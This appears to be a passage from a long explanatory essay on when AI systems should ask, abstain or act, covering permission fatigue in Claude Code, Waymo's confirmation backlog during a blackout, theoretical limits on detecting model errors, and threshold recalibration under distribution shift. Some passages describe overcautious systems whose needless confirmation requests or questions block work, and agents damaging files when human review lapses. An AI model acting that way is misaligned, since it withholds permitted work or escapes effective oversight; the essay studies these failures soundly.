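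Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study used Claude to classify the sessions and didn't measure whether the questions improved the results. It therefore shows that the agent asks more when tasks are harder, but not that it asks when a question would help.

### When everyone asks at once

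The ask-or-act rule treats the burden of a question as fixed, but a question is more of a burden when the person who must answer it is busy. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and switched off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

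According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation that they have made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

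Such a backlog can grow quickly. If a team can answer 60 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number it receives from 20 a minute to 90, the queue grows by 30 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. These figures are invented, because Waymo published neither the number of requests nor the length of the delays. A policy that works for a single car can fail for a fleet because the same event makes all the cars uncertain at once.

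A stopped car blocks the road for others, so waiting isn't a safe default here either. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. With this context, the cars need to request confirmation less often, but safety depends more on their own decisions being right.

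The same problem can arise on a smaller scale when one person supervises several software agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* treats that person's attention as a shared resource. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks. But an agent with other work to do can ask early and carry on while it waits, so the delay matters less.

### Users who approve without reading

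Even a quick answer is of little use if the user hasn't read the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to perform an action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't by itself prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to some kinds of question than to others.

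In a more direct test, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was using the results to promote an alternative. Still, the decline is what we would expect if people stop reading the requests.

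Such lapses can do serious harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make the effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

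The ask-or-act rule shows when such requests stop being worthwhile. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and the burden of a request for approval is equivalent to 1 unit. A reviewer who catches every dangerous action prevents 10 units of harm per request on average. One who catches 13.6% prevents only 1.36, and one who catches 5% prevents 0.50, which is less than the burden of the request. Asking more often can therefore make each request less useful if it leads reviewers to catch a smaller share of dangerous actions.

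Users who approve actions automatically may still be supervising. In Anthropic's earlier study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with long experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust.

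A question such as "What does the dog weigh?" is probably less vulnerable to careless approval, because the user can't answer it by clicking "approve". Wu's confirmation step lacks that protection, since the user only has to say yes.

Anthropic has replaced most permission requests in Claude Code with a classifier that blocks actions it judges dangerous. In the experiment, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Its judgments are estimates, so it can let dangerous actions through, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People may read these requests more carefully if they are rare, but even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

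## The case that no exact boundary can be drawn

Every method described so far declines some requests the system would have got right, lets some errors through, or does both. For yes-or-no questions, a short argument shows why this is hard to avoid.

### A map of the errors contains the answers

Suppose one program labels 1,000 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and a second program marks exactly the labels that are wrong. Reversing the marked labels would make all 1,000 correct, so the two programs together solve the task. Conversely, anyone who knows the correct labels can find the errors by comparing them with the first program's labels. Identifying exactly where a system fails is therefore as hard as answering every question correctly.

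This follows from the definition of a failure region and matters most where no program can answer every question. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Any system that must answer yes or no to every such question makes errors, and no program can determine exactly which answers are wrong. There must also be infinitely many errors, because a table of corrections could fix any finite number.

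The argument does not rule out an outer bound, because an outer bound also contains right answers. If the builders declare 200 of the mushrooms out of bounds and the program is wrong about 50 of them, reversing all 200 labels would correct 50 and make the other 150 wrong.

The same reasoning sets a minimum for wasted abstentions. If the builders know that the program is wrong about 70% of white mushrooms, they can reverse those labels and be wrong about only 30%. Once they have done this wherever it helps, at least half of the labels are right in any group they can identify. Abstaining on any such group therefore loses, on average, at least one right answer for every error it avoids.

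Reversal doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers. Learning that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia doesn't tell you which city is. A program that recognised errors in any proposed answer could still try candidates until one passed, but the search might take far longer than checking a single answer. Confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication, whereas finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search. Generate-and-check systems rely on this difference.

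### What a system that never errs must leave unanswered

A system can avoid every error by never answering. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines how much a system can answer without making errors. It considers any program that always finishes and outputs "yes", "no" or "abstain".

The limit comes from pairs of sets that no program can separate. Let A and B be two sets of questions with none in common. A separator is a set that contains all of A and none of B. The pair is computably inseparable if no separator has a program that decides, for every question, whether the question belongs to it.

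Suppose a system answers yes to every question in A and no to every question in B. The questions it answers yes to include all of A and none of B, so they form a separator, and anyone could decide whether a question belongs to it by running the system. If A and B are computably inseparable, no computation can decide membership in a separator, so no such system exists. Therefore, when yes is the right answer throughout A and no is the right answer throughout B, a system that never errs must abstain on at least one question in A or B.

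In a standard example, a system S tries to tell which programs output "yes" when they receive their own text as input and which output "no". For any such S, someone can write a program P that passes its input to S, outputs "no" if S answers "yes", and outputs "yes" otherwise. When P receives its own text, it outputs the opposite of any definite answer S gives, so S must either abstain on P or be wrong about it. An engineer could store the right answer for P in a table, but the enlarged system would have a new P. Engineers can therefore keep improving an error-free system of this kind without ever completing it.

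Imamura's main example uses a consistent mathematical theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The statements the theory proves and the statements it refutes are computably inseparable. This means that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may give any answer to the statements the theory leaves open.

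A search through all possible proofs eventually reaches every statement in A and B. But on a statement that the theory neither proves nor refutes, it runs for ever, and the user can't tell this from a search that is about to succeed. So a system that releases only proofs accepted by Lean's kernel needs a time limit, which means it will miss some theorems. Imamura also shows that for some harder pairs of sets, allowing a procedure to run for ever doesn't help.

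Since the proof uses only a system's inputs and outputs, it applies to hand-written rules as much as to neural networks. Designers can avoid this limit by narrowing the domain. For Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and for the elementary algebra of real numbers, a program can correctly decide whether any statement is true. A finite list of templates like Wu's is an even narrower domain. Proof-checking systems instead keep a wide domain and abstain more often.

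### Why a faithful imitator invents facts

Most of the errors that chatbot users see have little to do with computability. A model can't work out a patternless fact, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, if its training text doesn't contain it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum error rate from this kind of ignorance.

They call such facts arbitrary. One example is what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another, the year *The Shining* came out.

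The argument begins with the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If you remove one mention of a fact at random, the remaining text lacks that fact only if it appeared once. So if 20% of the mentions are of facts that appear once, roughly 20% of the facts in fresh text should be new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

A model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that probability on average. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that weren't in its training data. The model can't distinguish true statements of this kind from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

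With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n,

where M is the share of facts that appear once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. For a perfectly calibrated model with M = 20%, a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, the minimum is 20% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 19.3%. A much higher minimum isn't possible in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than M. It memorises the training facts and makes up new ones at rate M.

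The proof assumes that the training text contains only true statements, with at most one fact per document, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. The last assumption fails if people are predictable. For example, if the training text shows that somebody eats the same lunch every day, a model can guess tomorrow's lunch correctly.

For some kinds of fact, a model has no statistical reason to make errors. One kind follows from a rule, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523. Another is references to published articles, which usually appear many times in the training data, on authors' web pages and in indexes, rather than just once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have some other cause, such as a model too small to store all the real ones.

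Miscalibration is the main way a model can avoid this minimum hallucination rate. A model that only repeated facts from its training text would state no falsehoods, and its miscalibration would be about 20%, which lowers the minimum to roughly zero. A model that says "I don't know" also departs from imitating its training text. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and expect post-training to reduce it but make calibration somewhat worse. The bound therefore constrains a model fresh from pretraining, and doesn't rule out training a model to decline or using thresholds. It is also compatible with an accurate confidence score, which estimates the chance that an answer is right, not how often the model generates it.

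The formula predicts actual error rates poorly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) considered treating the inequality as an equation and fitting its coefficients, but they varied so much with model type, capacity and data that the study drew only qualitative conclusions. Miscalibration also depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown outside artificial experiments.

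### Why no threshold can promise 95% for every question

The guarantees for calibrated thresholds hold on average over inputs, but users would prefer a guarantee for their own question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how close a method can come to that guarantee without assumptions about the data.

Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's fall in blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, and is right 95% of the time. They restate a theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman about methods that promise 95% reliability for every patient. If such a method assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, its ranges must have infinite expected length for almost every patient whose exact characteristics don't recur.

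To see why, suppose the method predicts that a certain patient's blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15. Now imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that the blood pressure of patients almost identical to this one falls by 40. If such patients are one in a million, a sample of 1,000 records contains none of them 99.9% of the time. Such a sample gives the method no information about which world it came from, so the method returns the same range in both, and in the second world that range is wrong. To meet its guarantee in every possible world, the method would have to include 40 in the range, and every other number for the same reason.

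The argument also applies to yes-or-no questions. Each answer has to be in the prediction set about 95% of the time, so at least 90% of the time the set contains both, which amounts to abstaining.

A weaker promise might cover every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to keep it is to aim for correct ranges for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of its members would get a wrong range. Barber and colleagues prove that when patients' characteristics vary continuously, essentially no method can keep this promise with shorter ranges on average. The difficulty is that "every group" includes groups that someone draws around the errors afterwards. If a method is wrong about 5% of patients, a group made up of those patients and an equal number of others has an error rate of 50%. A promise to all groups is therefore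 close to a promise about the failure region itself.

Useful guarantees are possible when someone defines the groups in advance, as with the separate thresholds for dogs and reptiles. Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups. Their method finds the range required for each group, then gives each patient the widest range among the groups they belong to. These ranges are close to the best of their kind if the collection of groups is simple enough, as measured by its VC dimension, for the amount of data.

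Grouping each patient with similar patients can also work, but only with enough data for the number of characteristics. Suppose we define similarity as distance in a space with one dimension per characteristic, and require the guarantee to hold for any exchangeable data. With 1,000 examples, 2,001 dimensions are enough to make the crude method essentially the best available. Language models often represent text with vectors of several thousand dimensions, so "questions similar to this one" may be too rich a collection of groups for a typical calibration set.

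In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk advises aiming for guarantees that hold approximately or that improve as data accumulate. Guarantees that improve with data are possible if outcomes are assumed to change smoothly from one patient to the next. The version-space learners have a stronger guarantee because they assume that the correct rule is in the class. Questions that users repeat word for word are another exception, because an operator can measure the error rate on each one separately.

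### When a learner can recognise unfamiliar inputs

Another strategy is to answer familiar requests and decline the rest. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and its longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), examine when a system can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. The learner has to sort familiar inputs into their classes and flag everything else. The task is learnable if some algorithm comes arbitrarily close, as examples accumulate, to the best rule in its hypothesis class for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

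If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can occur in any combination, the task isn't learnable for any class of rules that offers at least two ways of dividing them. The problem is that the two kinds of input can overlap. Suppose a system trained on photographs of dogs may also be shown wolves, and some huskies look just like wolves in a photograph. The best rule accepts the doubtful photographs if wolves are rare and flags them if most of the animals are wolves. The training examples are all dogs, so they contain no information about how common wolves will be.

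Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, the task is not learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and contains rules that accept infinitely many inputs. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, and neural networks usually have one. Roughly speaking, any finite set of examples leaves gaps. A learner that accepts inputs in those gaps can miss unfamiliar ones, and one that flags them can reject familiar kinds of input that weren't in the examples.

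For standard fully connected networks, with no overlap, the task is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs of a fixed size meet that condition, but even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,398 possible versions, so a guarantee that depends on seeing enough of them may never take effect.

The more practical result assumes that there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and that inputs are bounded. The task is then learnable if and only if the class meets a compatibility condition. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best both at classifying familiar inputs and at flagging each kind of unfamiliar input that might come with it. Fang and colleagues think this is realistic for images that differ clearly in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

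*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) weakens the definition by also considering non-uniform learnability. Several negative results then become positive, although some cases without overlap remain unlearnable.

These theorems apply to any system that decides what to decline by judging whether an input resembles its training data. They don't apply to a grounder that compares a request with written templates, because people have already specified what counts as familiar. They also don't apply to Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, because it also uses a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

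### Detecting errors from correct examples alone

A detector could also monitor a model's outputs instead of users' questions. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, so that every true statement eventually appears. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it, and can check, for any statement, whether the model would produce it. After a finite time, it must settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

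For example, let statement k be "this program is still running after k steps". A model that asserts every one of these statements is right about all of them only if the program never stops.

Suppose the detector is given statement 1 repeatedly. It must eventually declare that the model errs, since statement 1 may be the only true one. Statement 2 then appears and repeats until the detector declares an error again. If this continues forever with each new statement, every statement is true and the model never errs, yet the detector declares an error infinitely often and never settles on the correct answer.

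Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a list of candidate worlds exactly when a learner could identify the true world from true statements alone. If the true world can be identified, a detector can identify it and compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, a learner can use a detector by treating each candidate world as a model's output. The true statements the learner sees eventually rule out worlds that lack one of them, and the detector eventually flags worlds that contain false statements. The learner picks the first world on the list that survives both tests.

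Work by Gold and Angluin from 1967 to 1980 showed that identification fails for many lists of worlds. Karbasi and colleagues say that no detector exists if the true statements are the multiples of some unknown number, but this example seems to be wrong. A learner can identify the true world by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which equals the unknown number once that number appears. A detector therefore exists by their own theorem, which doesn't depend on the example.

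Labelled errors make detection possible. If the detector eventually sees every statement labelled true or false, it can handle any list of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It checks whether the model would produce any statement labelled false and, if so, declares an error. In the running program's case, the label "false" on statement 500 is enough.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited, because the labels eventually amount to a complete answer key, and the detector can never determine that it has seen enough of them to clear the model. They leave open how many labels a useful detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. Still, the result is consistent with the way calibration sets and probes rely on labelled answers.

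### How much a worst case says about practice

Imamura describes his result as a worst-case theorem that doesn't estimate error rates or compare ways of abstaining. The inputs that make a system fail in such proofs can be peculiar. One example is a program built to contradict the system judging it, which a sales manager is unlikely to ask about.

The result about guarantees on individual questions is worst-case in a different sense. It affects almost every input, and only the hypothetical world in the proof is unusual. A doctor may reasonably assume that blood pressure doesn't behave differently for a tiny group of otherwise ordinary patients. But the proof also shows that 1,000 records couldn't confirm that assumption, so it has to come from medical knowledge. Fang and colleagues likewise point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and an operator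 has to judge whether they do.

Karbasi and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their simplifications. Their detector fails even with clean data and unlimited time, which they take as a strong indication that real detection is harder still. This argument is only partly convincing, because their task is also unusually strict. The detector has to detect even one falsehood among infinitely many statements, whereas an operator may be content to know that fewer than 5% of released answers are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a similarly relaxed task, in which the detector only has to determine whether the share of falsehoods exceeds some threshold.

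The worst-case theorems are most useful for rejecting claims such as that a system answers every mathematical question and is never wrong. They are much less useful for predicting how often a system must abstain. The sound Python verifier mentioned earlier proved only 2% of its test programs correct. Undecidability implies that any such verifier will fail to prove some correct programs, but those failures could be as rare as one in a million.

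## Whether a system can tell that it has left its domain

A boundary helps users only if the system declines requests outside it. This is the first real difference between the structural and statistical approaches. Wu's sales-reporting system refuses any request that matches none of its templates, whereas a system with a calibrated threshold gives any answer that scores high enough, however unfamiliar the request. Defenders of thresholds can reply that operators can measure a change and recalibrate, and that a declared domain is only as good as the method for detecting requests outside it.

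### How much risk a shift can add

The damage a shift can do to a threshold has a simple limit. Suppose calibration keeps the joint risk at or below a target α for requests like the old ones. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. The probability of a wrong answer can therefore rise by at most that distance:

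joint risk on new requests ≤ α + distance.

Suppose a tenth of requests are now of a kind that never occurred before, and the rest are unchanged. The distance is then 0.10, and with a target of 0.05 the limit is 0.15. If the system answers all the new requests and gets them all wrong, its joint risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.145, so the limit could not be much lower.

Selective risk can rise faster. If the system used to answer half of all requests, a joint risk of 5% meant 10% of its answers were wrong. After the change it answers 55% of requests, and 26% of its answers are wrong.

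In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) prove a version of this bound that uses the distance between pairs, each made up of an answer's score and whether the answer is right. The distance between inputs also works if the same input would still produce the same score and grade. It fails if the right answers have changed, because the risk can then rise while the inputs look the same.

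The bound explains what can go wrong, but operators can rarely use it to certify anything. Estimating the distance between the pairs requires graded answers from the new domain, and an operator with enough of those can recalibrate instead.

Chen and Li also tested what happens without recalibration. They set a limit of 6.5% on wrong answers, as a share of all problems, and calibrated a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one set of mathematics problems. The model made so few errors there that the procedure imposed no cutoff and released every finished answer. On a harder set, the same rule gave wrong answers to 9.8% of problems under a short output limit and 12.8% under a longer one. Recalibrating on 300 labelled problems from the harder set reduced these figures to 3.7% and 5.8%. Right answers also fell, from 25.3% to 17.8% of problems under the short output limit and from 30.5% to 24.3% under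 the longer one.

### Fourteen failures in sixteen transfers

Kotte ran a harsher version of this test. He calibrated thresholds for a name-finding task on news text, then applied them to social media posts and to another collection of labelled names. He also calibrated thresholds on trivia questions and applied them to questions people had typed into Google. Of the 16 transfers, 14 missed the target selective risk of 10%.

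In these transfers, the models' average loss on the new data was between 0.40 and 0.84, so by Kotte's abstention floor any method would have had to decline at least a third of the inputs, and 82% in the worst case. The result shows that a threshold gives no warning when models do this badly on new data. It doesn't show how well thresholds work after a mild change.

One remedy is to adjust the threshold as errors come in. Kotte tried a standard method for doing this, adaptive conformal inference, with seven step sizes, and 14 of the 16 transfers still missed the target. But the printed update rule is odd, because it lowers the threshold after too many errors. The system answers when its score is above the threshold, so lowering it would release more answers. If the experiments used the rule in that form, we can learn little about adaptation from their failure.

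A more general argument doesn't depend on that detail. Suppose a system learns whether an answer was right only after releasing it. Until it releases one, it has no evidence about the new domain, so it behaves the same way whether its answers there would be good or bad. If it ever answers, some shift would make those answers wrong. Kotte proves that no method with this kind of feedback can guarantee the target under arbitrary shifts and still answer anything. KWIK learners avoid this problem only by assuming that the correct rule is in their class.

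Kotte then tested a monitor that is given the right answer to every input, including those it declined. It keeps a running statistical test for each threshold and releases answers only while the evidence supports the target. It had no violations on the same 16 transfers, but a monitor can avoid violations by declining every input. The answering rates Kotte highlights, 65% to 97%, come from easier input streams where the target was achievable.

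This requirement also limits where the monitor is useful, because an operator who already has the right answer to every question doesn't need the model. The monitor makes sense where the right answer becomes known later anyway, as with a forecast, or where a checker that takes little effort to run can supply it.

### When hard questions become more common

A shift can be much smaller than a move to a new data set. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, kept the same school science questions and changed only the mix of difficulty. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix that was half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy. A different model's scores determined which questions counted as hard.

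The target was an error rate of 10% among released answers. The table shows how often each method exceeded it in 500 random splits of the data.

| Model | One threshold for all questions | One threshold per difficulty group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 7% |

Separate thresholds help because, if at most 10% of the released answers in each group are wrong, then at most 10% are wrong in any mix of the groups. A single threshold does not guarantee this, as the example of the veterinary assistant in a reptile clinic showed.

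The shift causes only some of the violations in the first column. Even when the mix stayed the same, the error rate under the single threshold exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method is supposed to allow only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Their procedure also picks the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried, and they count a violation whenever the observed error rate on the test questions is above 10%, which can happen by chance. The shift probably accounts for 20 to 30 percentage points.

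Protecting every group at once reduces coverage. In a test without any shift, a stricter version of the method that does this lowered coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama, and from 29% to 8% for Gemma, whose scores ranked its answers poorly. Somebody also has to assign each new request to a group, and a request that belongs to none has no protection.

Operators can cause a shift themselves by changing the prompt. When Salem and colleagues prompted Qwen to reason step by step, 20% of the answers that passed the old threshold were wrong, twice the target. Recalibrating the threshold for the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. Rewriting the prompt in formal language made almost no difference. It's hard to see how anyone could have predicted which edit would matter without testing both.

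A shift can also make a threshold too strict. Llama answered 29% of the science questions when the team used a threshold calibrated on a harder benchmark, and 70% when they calibrated the threshold on science questions. With 25 labelled questions for recalibration, the team could certify nothing, because even 25 right answers in a row leave an upper bound of 11% on the error rate. Llama answered 28% of the questions after recalibration with 50 examples, and 70% with 500.

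### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

If recalibration works, the remaining problem is knowing when to do it. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick one option from a list, such as the department that should receive a customer's message. They certified thresholds for a 10% error rate, then tested them under nine kinds of shift with three training runs each. With a learned risk score, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 of 27 tests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and in 3 of 27 for one with 4 billion. With the model's highest option probability as the score, it exceeded the target in 15 and 5 tests, respectively.

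Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so these are only counts of observed violations. A count can also be low because the system rarely answers. At a target of 5%, their full system had no violations, but it answered at most 1.4% of the shifted inputs on average.

They also simulated streams of 200 normal requests followed by 200 from a changed source, and measured how often different monitors raised an alarm. The table compares a monitor that measures how far a request's text is from familiar text with one that tracks how often the model picks each option. Each range covers the results for the two models.

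| What changed | Alarm from unfamiliar text | Alarm from the mix of chosen options |
|---|---|---|
| The subject of the requests | 97–98%, after about 12 requests | 94–97%, after about 10 |
| Requests that no option covers | 98%, after about 7 | 94–98%, after about 10 |
| How common each right answer is | 0% | 95–99%, after about 36 |
| The list of options | 0–1% | 64–70%, after about 90 |

The first monitor can't detect the third kind of change because each request still looks normal. If a support desk suddenly receives mostly billing questions, each one resembles earlier billing questions. The second monitor detects this change but also raises a false alarm in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams.

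An alarm means that the requests have changed, not that the answers are wrong. Saeed and colleagues tried to predict errors from unfamiliarity alone and scored 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models, where 0.5 is chance. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, and the models made confident mistakes on some that looked familiar. These results weaken the common advice to answer what looks familiar and decline the rest, which also faces the separate problem of the learnability limits in the previous section.

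In their most informative test, the team removed the right option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong. The full system declined only about 40% of these requests. In the run where the team traced requests through the system, its monitor for unfamiliar text flagged none of them, because the wording of the requests had not changed.

The system also switches to a stricter threshold after an alarm, with mixed results. On general-knowledge questions, the switch lowered the share of streams that exceeded the target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests that no option covered, it raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%, because the model answered fewer requests and those it still answered were no safer.

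### When to withhold the certificate

An operator can also ask before deployment whether any threshold is good enough for the new requests. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who wants to guarantee both that at most a share α of released answers are wrong and that the system answers at least a share β of requests. The second guarantee rules out a system that meets the first by answering almost nothing.

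The procedure either picks a threshold and certifies both promises, or issues no certificate. It counts as valid if the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most δ, whatever the new domain is like. It uses labelled examples from the old domain and unlabelled requests from the new one. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs may change but the right answer to each input stays the same. It also assumes that no input becomes more than B times as common in the new domain.

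Liu and colleagues prove that, even under those assumptions, no valid procedure can reliably certify every domain that deserves it, however much data it has. To see why, suppose a system gets half of its questions right, with no visible pattern, and no question ever repeats. The new requests might come entirely from the half it gets right or entirely from the half it gets wrong. In both cases, no question has become more than twice as common. The labelled old questions and the unlabelled new ones look the same either way, so a procedure that certified the domain in the good case would also certify it in the bad case.

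The remedy is to divide inputs into a fixed number of types beforehand and assume that all inputs of one type rise or fall in frequency together. An operator can then count how common each type is before and after the change. The types resemble the groups of Salem and colleagues, and people again have to choose them.

How much data this takes depends on how close the promised coverage, β, is to the highest coverage any threshold could reach at the permitted error rate. To halve the gap, the operator needs roughly four times as many labelled examples and four times as many unlabelled requests.

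In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 when given the exact change in the mix, but in only 8 when it estimated the change from data. The audit found no violations in either case. Three methods without the double guarantee violated at least one of its two conditions by a statistically clear margin in 40, 108 and 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues tested a realistic shift, from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, the procedure issued no certificate. A later analysis estimated that no threshold could have met both conditions there.

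Eight certificates is few for 1,024 settings, but the refusals are useful to an operator who would otherwise have deployed the old threshold. They don't help a user after deployment, because they apply to a whole stream of requests and can't show which answers are bad.

### A declared domain on the road

Engineers of automated vehicles declare a driving system's limits in advance by specifying the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, calls these conditions the operational design domain.

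The levels differ in who must detect the edge of the domain. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver supervises it and must judge whether conditions are suitable. At level 3, the system drives by itself inside its domain, and it must detect that it is about to leave and ask a person to take over in time. At level 4, it must also handle the exit itself by reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped at the side of the road. J3016 only classifies systems, so a declared domain doesn't prove that a system is safe inside it.

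A fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 shows why declaring a system's domain is not enough if the system does not detect when it is outside it. A Tesla Model 3 drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway, about ten seconds after the driver had switched on Autopilot, a level 2 system. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it there. The Board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, and listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions as a contributing factor. This limit was easy to check, since a map could have shown that the road was unsuitable, but the car had not been made to check it.

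Other limits depend on what the car perceives at the time. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and started the usual fallback, pulling over. The fallback relied on the same perception that had just failed, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet.

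Waymo's cars recognised the dark traffic lights in the San Francisco power cut, but their requests for confirmation piled up. Detecting the edge of its domain is therefore not enough for a system to exit safely, though it is necessary.

### A declared domain in the clinic

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first medical device to give a screening result for an eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The authorization covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA warned against using the device in pregnancy, when retinopathy can progress very quickly.

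The device can report that a patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that the test is negative and the patient should return in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it reports "insufficient quality" and gives no result.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested the device on 900 people at ten primary care sites. The device produced a result for 96.1% of the patients whose disease status the researchers could establish. It detected 87.2% of the cases of more-than-mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients.

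Of the 819 patients in the main analysis, 198 had the disease, and the device missed 25 of them. It also wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who didn't have it. All 90 errors came from photographs that had passed the quality check. The check detects poor photographs, but most of these errors must have had other causes, so the device can still misread a photograph that passes.

The device also can't detect a patient outside the authorized group. Pregnancy and earlier diagnoses are in the patient's records, so clinic staff have to check for them. *The SEE Study* (Wolf et al., 2021) used the device on 310 children and young people with diabetes, nearly all below the authorized age. The device gave a result for about 97% of them and correctly cleared about 79% of those without the disease, well below the figure for adults, although the two studies used different reference standards. Few participants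 had the disease, so the study gives little evidence about missed cases. Researchers were watching for mistakes in the study, but a clinic that ignored the age limit would have seen almost no refusals to suggest a problem.

Real-world conditions can also make a quality check reject images far more often. Beede and colleagues (2020) followed a similar system from Google in Thai clinics, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Patients whose images were rejected could have to travel to a specialist at another hospital, even if their eyes were healthy.

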